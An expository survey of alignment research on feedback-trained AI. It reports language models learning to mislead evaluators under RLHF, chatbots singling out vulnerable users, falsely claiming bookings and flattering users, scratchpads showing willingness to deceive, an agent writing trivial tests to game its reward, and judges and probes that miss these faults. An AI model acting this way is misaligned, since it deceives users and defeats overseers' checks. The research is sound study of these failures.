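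If manipulation is defined by its effect, the assistant manipulated Ben but not Ann, because Ben made a worse choice than he would have made with better advice. To check this, a judge would have to follow users after the conversation and estimate what they would otherwise have done. This definition also counts honest mistakes as manipulation. And if an assistant has changed what someone values, that person may sincerely report being better off.

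If manipulation depends on intent, the assistant that chose its advice by predicted rating manipulated Ann too, even though she received the best advice available. Her transcript cannot show how the assistant chose, but a researcher might find out by changing something about Ann that affects only her likely rating and seeing whether the advice changes.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in defining intent without requiring access to an agent's mind. Under this definition, an agent influences something intentionally if it influences that thing and has an incentive to do so. An engineer could use a causal diagram to look for such control incentives in the training set-up before the system has produced any output. As with tampering, though, the diagram cannot show what a trained network has learned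 to pursue.

### Answers that convince without being correct

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an idea similar to the feedback hypothesis, but about facts instead of values. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It models the vault well enough to detect when a thief has tricked the camera. Its developers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train it to answer questions, using cases where people are confident of the answer.

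Two ways of answering would fit that training. The AI could report what it knows about the vault, or it could act as a human simulator, working out what a person watching the camera would believe and saying that. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right. When a thief has fooled the camera, the answers differ, and the person would mark the honest one wrong. Better cameras would make such cases rarer, but the AI could also simulate a person with better cameras.

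Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to exploit human mistakes of this kind. In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people judge a set of outputs, developers train a second model to imitate those judgements, and that second model then supplies the reward.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it with two different reward models. One learned from how people with no time limit judged similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark,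 because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew the right answers. After training, the model's accuracy had barely changed in any of the three settings, but it won approval more often.

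| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, the student evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained than they would have by guessing at random. Reduced effort does not explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

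Training made the models' errors harder to detect. The question-answering model still invented evidence, but that evidence was more persuasive, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. One program written by a trained model passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent. Yet the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no helper functions, so the evaluator had to rely on tests.

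Wen and colleagues then trained the models with a better object-level reward, based on whether the answer was correct or whether the program passed every test in the benchmark, and had people evaluate the outputs for 160 of the questions. This time accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. The question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, which is unsurprising, since the new reward did not depend on them.

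So checking against the truth removed most of the problem without anyone examining how the models reached their answers. Giving people unlimited time to judge was not enough, because the model in the first row of the table had learned from such judgements. The remedy also requires somebody to know the truth. Here, several untimed readers had established the answer to each question, and untimed programmers had written an average of 34 tests for each problem. Developers can do this for a benchmark, but most of what people ask an assistant has no such answer key.

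The study tested one process-level method, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Other researchers had used probes to detect bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared, with a score of 99.3 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Wen and colleagues adapted and improved the method, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model. One possible reason is that the model had no internal record of which of its convincing programs failed, since it was fairly small and training had favoured whatever looked right.

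This result also poses a problem for definitions based on incentives. The models misled people even though no person took part in their training against these rewards, so strictly speaking they had no incentive to influence anybody's beliefs.

### Users who are easier to please

An assistant trained on feedback from its own users can learn what works on each of them, whereas Wen's model had no information about its individual evaluators and could learn only what works on people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies this using language models that play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on the results.

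They built four kinds of conversation:

- Users talked to a chatbot as they would to a therapist, and wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see.
- Users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot after deciding.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

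The chatbot behaved well at first in almost all of these conversations, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. On political questions, it became extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear and agreeing with even the most extreme opinions.

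In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. These users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others had backgrounds suggesting independence. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this whether or not it was told that the vulnerable users were gullible.

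This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. But even if the chatbot harms every vulnerable user, the share of harmful conversations rises by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

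Judging outputs can still expose this manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot two conversations that differed only in the user's character, and it gave different advice. This is the experiment needed in Ann's case, and it doesn't require access to the network. But the tester has to guess which feature of the user matters, and the researchers note that such checks have to use conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

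Reading the chatbot's reasoning gave mixed results. The researchers asked a chatbot from the therapy setting to think in a private scratchpad before answering, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified bad advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes misread what the user had said to do so. Many of the scratchpad texts also revealed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their own good that did not show in its messages to them. A reviewer would have found much to object to in these texts, but one who accepted the stated motive would have concluded that the chatbot meant well. Williams and colleagues also caution that such texts may not reflect how a model really reaches its answers.

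The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour. A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with users, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

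### Outside judges and later ratings

Ben's engineer suggests an obvious remedy, letting someone other than the user judge the conversation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that the chatbot would not learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

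The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, they stopped the chatbot from claiming that it had made a booking but encouraged it to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to recognise as harmful.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge could recognise harmful behaviour well, and it vetoed a large share of the conversations. The chatbot trained only on those that passed, including borderline cases, but still learned to behave in ways the judge would have vetoed. So a judge can be right about nearly every conversation it sees and still fail to prevent harmful behaviour, because a model may learn more harmful behaviour than the approved examples show. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even in 2024, and a more capable one would probably have passed fewer borderline cases.

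Mixing ordinary safety training into each round helped less. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot remained harmful in the therapy conversations. But it scored better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the remedy had worked.

Waiting before asking for a rating would help with some of these behaviours. A traveller who finds at the airport that she has no booking will change her mind about the assistant. But a traveller whom the assistant talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed, and might give the same good rating a month later.

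Delaying the rating can make things worse, as it did in the advice conversations. Users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, and those who had chosen the harmful action had a good experience at first. After twenty years, a smoker might think very differently of the advice to start, but no developer can wait that long for a reward. Delay also offers little protection when the assistant has changed what someone values, because that person will still have the changed values when giving the later rating.

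### Removing the reason to influence people

Another approach is to design a learner that gains nothing by influencing its teacher. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out what this requires for an agent that learns what to pursue while already pursuing it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent can only discover those facts. Formally, some fixed rule η must exist for which

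P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The left side is the probability that the learning process ρ gives to a reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. On the right, μ ranges over the possible environments, and ξ is the agent's prior over them. The agent's actions can change the last factor by helping it find out which environment it is in, but they cannot change η, which fixes the reward functions that go with each environment.

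A weaker property is that the agent cannot push the result in a direction it prefers. Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In their example, a child will take up the career recommended by whichever parent she asks first. Banking would bring her a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

| What the child believes | Type of learning process | What her choice of parent does |
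|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since both would tell her the same |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if they disagree, though she cannot tell in advance which way |
| Her mother will say banking and her father medicine | Riggable | Decides the career, as she knows in advance |

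Feedback can harm a learner that can manipulate it. Suppose a child asks a parent which career to choose. The mother will say banking and the father medicine, and asking the mother costs one point in either career. The child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1, although asking her is worse whichever career is right. In a simulated version where both parents would say medicine, the agent avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it remained undecided between the careers, so it went straight for the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. It earned −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

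Unriggable processes can fail too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is then supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it earns a reward for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

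An assistant that accepts the feedback hypothesis has a riggable learning process, because what it says affects which values it will later "learn". Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any such process uninfluenceable, as in the counterfactual reward functions that Everitt and colleagues proposed against tampering. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody turned it on, what it writes doesn't change which reward it should maximise.

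This would protect Ben from an assistant that manipulated his opinions, but the assistant would also ignore any change of mind that came from good advice. Without its advice, he would never have heard about the valve and would have wanted a new boiler, so the assistant would act on that preference. The designers could instead ask what Ben would have wanted after hearing the relevant facts from someone trustworthy, but they would have to say which facts are relevant. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to work out a great deal in advance.

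Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive for only part of the world. They call a part delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's political opinions are an example. Their path-specific objective gives an agent credit for the effects of its actions on reward, except for effects that pass through the delicate part. If Z_a is the state of the delicate part after action a, and Z_ā its state after some harmless default action, then, leaving out later steps, the agent chooses the action that maximises

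U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, but the agent could push him into the river. A standard agent pushes him and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores each plan as if he were still on the path. This makes the short way worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, without seeking to cause them.

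To use this method on an assistant, designers would need to estimate what a user's opinions would have been after a different reply. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot establish such effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Much sycophancy would also remain, because an assistant that agrees with a user's politics, or tells Ben what he hopes to hear, earns its rating from existing opinions and wishes without needing to change them.

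When a change in users' preferences is itself the problem, removing a system's incentive to cause it may not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated service that recommends articles, treating users' preferences as delicate. A standard system gradually made its users more predictable. Path-specific versions slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Accurate recommendations repeatedly showed people the same topics, and the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences a little.

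## Correct mathematical answers reached by faulty steps

A mathematics problem with a known answer is a simpler test of object-level feedback than a task rated by a person, whom an assistant can flatter into giving a good rating. Checking against an answer key always gives the correct verdict on the answer, so an error can go undetected only if it is in the steps.

Suppose a baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and then sells ten rolls. A language model works out how many are left:

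1. Four trays of twelve make 46 rolls.
2. Taking 10 from 46 leaves 38.
3. The baker has 38 rolls left.

The answer is right because the errors cancel. The first step loses two rolls and the second gains two. A marker with only the answer key gives the solution full marks. A marker who checks each step separately gives it one mark out of three, for the last line, and a marker who stops at the first mistake gives it zero.

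### Training a judge of answers and a judge of steps

As in RLHF, a reward model takes the place of the marker during training. An outcome reward model learns from verdicts on final answers, and a process reward model learns from verdicts on steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both kinds at DeepMind. (Jonathan Uesato also led the REALab experiments on tampering.)

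They trained the outcome reward model in four stages:

1. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem.
2. A program compared each final answer with the key.
3. If the answer matched, the program labelled every step of that solution correct. If not, it labelled every step incorrect.
4. A second language model learned to predict these labels from the problem and the steps so far.

For the process reward model, people read fewer solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. The baker's solution would get three "correct" labels from the answer key and three "incorrect" ones from a human reader.

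Either reward model can then choose among many attempts at a new problem. The researchers added up the scores of all the solutions that shared a final answer, took the answer with the largest total, and picked the highest-scoring solution that gave it. With four attempts at the baker's problem and some invented scores, it might go like this:

| Solution | Final answer | Outcome model's score | Process model's score |
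|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 10 = 38 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 10 = 38 | 38 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 10 = 28 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 20 = 28 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both models choose 38, by 1.65 to 1.10 and by 0.95 to 0.20, so comparing their final answers would show no difference. But the outcome model picks the solution with two mistakes, while the process model picks the sound one.

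### Counting wrong answers and wrong steps separately

Uesato and colleagues reported two error rates on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution.

| How the model learned | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Step error |
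|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

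The models in the first two rows got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained only on right answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers, which checking against an answer key would not reveal. In one problem, a man changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total for two days.

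The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Part of this gap could be trivial. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, outcome labels mark the first four steps incorrect too, and no model could predict the mistake from those steps. But the researchers found similar results when they looked at the last step alone.

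They suspect that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. Suppose a hundred training solutions to the baker's problem begin with 46 rolls, and three of them reach the correct answer, 38, through a lucky second mistake. No single answer shows that the first step is wrong, but a model trained on all hundred learns that 46 usually leads to a wrong answer, so it gives a low score even to the three that the answer key marked correct.

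The model in the last row of the table provides the best evidence for object-level feedback. Apart from five worked examples in its prompt, it learned only from final answers, through the outcome reward model, and its step error was less than half that of the model in the third row. These figures are rough, because raters judged only 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. The third row's 12.4 percent is midway between the 2.1 percent of answers in which both raters found a mistake and the 22.8 percent in which at least one did.

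Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Manipulation, by contrast, can raise an assistant's ratings.

### Eight hundred thousand step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's 2023 announcement on process supervision, was more favourable to step labels. It used models based on GPT-4 and problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model, so each contained at least one mistake that the model had missed.

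The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If it gave the baker's three steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.018.

Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solutions that the process reward model ranked highest had the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model's choices and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. The process model also did better on 234 recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 72.9 percent right compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model.

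A program graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so a solution with two cancelling errors would have counted as a success. The comparison therefore shows that step labels help to find right answers, but its figures do not measure faulty steps. The researchers also did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, although OpenAI presented training a model to produce reasoning people endorse as a benefit of process supervision.

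The two reward models had also learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained three small reward models on identical solutions. One learned from a label on each step, another from a single label on each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. The model trained on step labels did best, and the one trained on final-answer checks did worst.

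The second model beat the third because the large model could reject a right answer reached by wrong steps, and the answer check could not. Some of the advantage of process supervision therefore came from not rewarding lucky answers, and the rest came from showing where the mistake was. Lightman and colleagues think the second model is the more relevant comparison, because the MATH dataset arguably overstates how often a wrong method gives a right answer.

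In DeepMind's experiments, final-answer errors had been about the same under process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between that result and theirs to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, but process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as they added more step labels.

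### Harder problems and written proofs

Models reach right answers by wrong methods more often on some harder problems. Mahdavi and colleagues analysed solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports their finding that when OpenAI's o1 gave a correct final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time. The figure was 14.3 percent for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

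Later models did better but still reached some correct answers by faulty steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions that a baseline model had sometimes answered correctly, but never by valid reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 4 in 29, and o4-mini had a rate of 12 in 25. Because the questions were selected this way, both rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

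Giving a model tools can also improve its answers while making its reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared seven models with and without tools. On average, the models got more answers right with tools but reasoned worse.

Marking a whole proof avoids relying on the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times, and experts marked each attempt out of seven. Models of this kind could match top human competitors in contests that check only a final numerical answer, but on these proofs the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5 percent.

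Many attempts at proofs simply failed, so a low mark does not always mean that a model reached a right answer by faulty steps. But Petrov and colleagues saw habits that rewards for final answers would encourage. Models noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which often works when only the final number is graded. On a problem that required finding all the whole numbers with a certain property, QwQ, an open model, correctly worked out that every even number had it, then gave 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

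The models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not solved it. Models were also unreliable at marking the proofs, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. The experts gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5.

### DeepSeek's verifier and its own faulty steps

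Eight months later, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much better judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its faults and gives it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score s′ came to their score s:

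reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This formula bases the reward only on the verifier's final score, so it can reward a right answer reached by wrong steps, which is the problem the verifier was supposed to solve. A verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a hopeless proof 0 while citing faults that the proof does not contain.

Shao and colleagues noticed this and had experts rate the verifier's lists of faults as well. They trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs were no more accurate than before. Checking the scores alone would have missed the improvement. However, the quality figure may be too high, because the verifier was trained with rewards that depended on the meta-verifier's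 ratings. The meta-verifier had also learned only by matching experts' scores, and could have the same fault.

The researchers then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. Provided the response is in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

A worthless proof receives no reward if the model rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and correctly identifies its faults. The full reward of 1 requires a complete proof and an accurate assessment of it.

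On hard problems, the finished model keeps a pool of candidate proofs and revises the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes 64 separate checks. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof, unlike the models that Petrov and colleagues tested.

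Success in contests did not show that AI systems could do research mathematics. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians gave leading systems ten unpublished questions from their own work, under the name First Proof. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), the systems failed nearly all of them, producing long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance. Questions like these have no published answers to check against, so an expert has to read the proof to find the fault.

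### Learned judges and formal checks

Process reward models, which score every step of a solution, have turned out to be less reliable than the results of 2023 suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which extends step-checking to laboratory protocols, also cites two benchmarks that show the limits of these models.

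*EST-PRM* (2026) changed solutions without affecting their correctness, for example by adding steps that restated earlier ones. This shifted the scores, and different models failed in different ways. If a model averages its step scores, padding could hide an error. For example, a solution with one bad step scored at 0.10 and three good ones at 0.95 would average 0.74, but adding twelve harmless restatements at 0.95 would raise the average to 0.90. If the model multiplies the scores instead, padding lowers the score, even for a sound solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.82, and forty give 0.45.

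A model trained against a judge that scores its steps can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a risk that *VeriGate* (2026) attributes to imperfect labels. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports experiments in which models earned nearly perfect scores for their steps while getting fewer than 4 percent of answers right. Even if the human labels behind a process reward model are accurate, the reward model only imitates them and can still make mistakes.

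In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks each step against the rules of logic. To prove that A implies (B implies A), for example, one can assume A, assume B, repeat A, conclude that B implies A, and then conclude the whole statement. The program accepts each line only if it follows by a permitted rule from lines already available. It would reject the claim that 4 × 12 = 46 no matter what came next, so a proof could not reach a correct answer through two errors that cancel.

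Petrov and colleagues point out drawbacks. A small slip can make the program reject an otherwise valid proof, and models are better at writing ordinary language than formal proofs. Somebody also has to translate the problem correctly, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. One compromise is to use formal tools to produce labels for training a model to judge steps, as Kamoi and colleagues did in work that *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. This saves human labelling, but the trained model can still make mistakes.

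Even a formal check covers only the written steps, which may not resemble the computation that produced them.

### What honest totals can reveal

The theorem of Jia and colleagues seems to make step labels unnecessary, because a learner can do nearly as well with honest totals. It fits step rewards r to the observed totals R by minimising the sum over all solutions of

( r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step H) − R )²

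Suppose a marker gives one point for each sound step but reports only the total. The learner sees that a solution with two sound steps scores 2, and that replacing either step alone with an unsound one lowers the total to 1. It can then predict that making both replacements will give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, without having seen that solution. This is why the theorem requires coverage of each step in its situation, but not of every complete solution.

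Jia and colleagues show why it is hard for a learner to overrate one step, underrate another and still match every total. If many solutions pass through the same halfway point, the second half of a solution does not depend on how it got there. If the learner misjudged the first halves by different amounts, no single error in a second half could offset them all, so some pairings would produce wrong totals. The guarantee still concerns the value of whole solutions and does not extend to identifying which step was wrong.

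An answer key does not supply these totals. The marker in the example read the steps before adding up the points, and would give the baker's solution a low mark, although it would get full marks under the answer key. The theorem also applies to the key's marks if the whole reward is placed on the last line, but the learner would then recover only a reward for right answers. The theorem shows that a marker need not report a verdict on each step, but someone still has to judge the steps.

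Some developers try to avoid that work by estimating step labels from outcomes. They let a model finish a solution many times from a given point and count how often it reaches the right answer. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to that success rate. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem 60 percent of the time:

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
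| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 48 − 10 = 38 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 46 − 10 = 38 | 0.05 | 1.00 | +0.95 |

The second mistake gets the highest mark in the table because it leads back to the right answer. The advantages in a solution always add up to the final success rate minus the initial one, so both solutions total +0.40, as would any other that reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding advantages leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding outcomes. That is reassuring if only outcomes matter, but when the outcome is just a right answer, these step labels penalise faulty reasoning no more than checking the final answer does.

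Coverage is also harder to achieve in text than in the example. Suppose a new solver takes 20 steps and at each one makes a choice that the old solver made one time in ten. If each step depends only on a running total, and both solvers reach the same totals equally often, the coverage ratio is 10. If each step depends on all the text so far, the ratio is 10 to the power of 20, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a common method of training language models on preferences. Their guarantee for totals also covers only data collected in advance, not the new solutions that a model writes as it trains. A neural network may still learn from similar steps in different texts, as DeepMind's outcome reward model seems to have done.

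### Finding a question the method gets wrong

A pupil can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and the same trick turns 26/65 into 2/5. Both answers are right. But the trick also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2, so a teacher who sees only the answers can then tell that something is wrong. The models that relied on patterns in small cases can be tested the same way. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

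Object-level feedback misses faulty mathematical steps in practice, but it could in principle catch them as long as the fault sometimes changes an answer. An examiner who can't see the model's reasoning can still write a question that the faulty method gets wrong, and the answer key stays correct whatever the model does. This independent check is missing when a rating has been corrupted or a reward button seized.

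A method that is right 95 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of answering 100 independent questions without a mistake, so checking those answers against a key would almost certainly show that it is faulty. But a research mathematician may have only one question and no answer key. The only way to find the fault before relying on the result is then to read the steps or have a program check them.

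Some faults never change an answer. A model might skip the justification for a claim only when the claim is true, and nobody looking only at final answers could distinguish it from a model that always knew the justification. This does not matter to someone who needs only the answers, but someone who needs to check the argument can ask for the missing step and grade it.

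## Agents that write their own tests

Programmers often lack the kind of answer key used in mathematics, so they rely on tests. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return. If an AI system writes both the program and its tests, it partly controls how its work is graded.

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a small version of this situation. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives.) An agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and worked in two steps:

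1. It wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model judged whether each test had a valid input and the correct expected output. The judge's instructions did not mention coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests checked.
2. It wrote a program. The reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary RL, the agent was cheating consistently. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Every test was correct, and its program passed all ten by returning whatever list it received.

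The researchers also ran the programs on tests that the agents had not written. They compared ordinary RL with their own method, MONA, over ten training runs each. Ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on the held-out tests.

The ordinary agent began testing a narrower range of inputs before the scores showed any cheating. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. Partway through training, the ordinary agent tested its program only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences.

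Better object-level feedback would have caught this error, since the held-out tests did. MONA is meant for tasks where the overseer has no such tests and does not know what to look for.

Gemini was already too good at these problems for RL to improve it, so the researchers used an artificial setup, telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

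### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards that come after it, however late they arrive. If r_i is the reward at step i and T is the last step, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_i + E[ γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r_T ]

E is the expected value, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can discount later rewards. This is how RL finds long plans that nobody taught the agent, including plans that make later rewards easier to get.

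MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, which is based on how much the overseer expects the action to help later. The overseer again gives this approval before the result is known. Training therefore encourages only planning that makes sense to the overseer.

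In the coding task, the judge's score for the tests served as approval. Both agents got the same scores from the same judge. The only difference was that MONA treated each step as a separate episode, so the reward for the program could not influence how the agent wrote tests.

Suppose the agent is choosing between two sets of tests for the sorting problem. The scores below are invented, but the weights come from the experiment, which multiplied the judge's score by 0.1 and deducted 0.002 for each character of the program.

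| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward for step 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Program the agent would then write | Passes 9 of 10 tests, 200 characters | Passes 10 of 10 tests, 40 characters |
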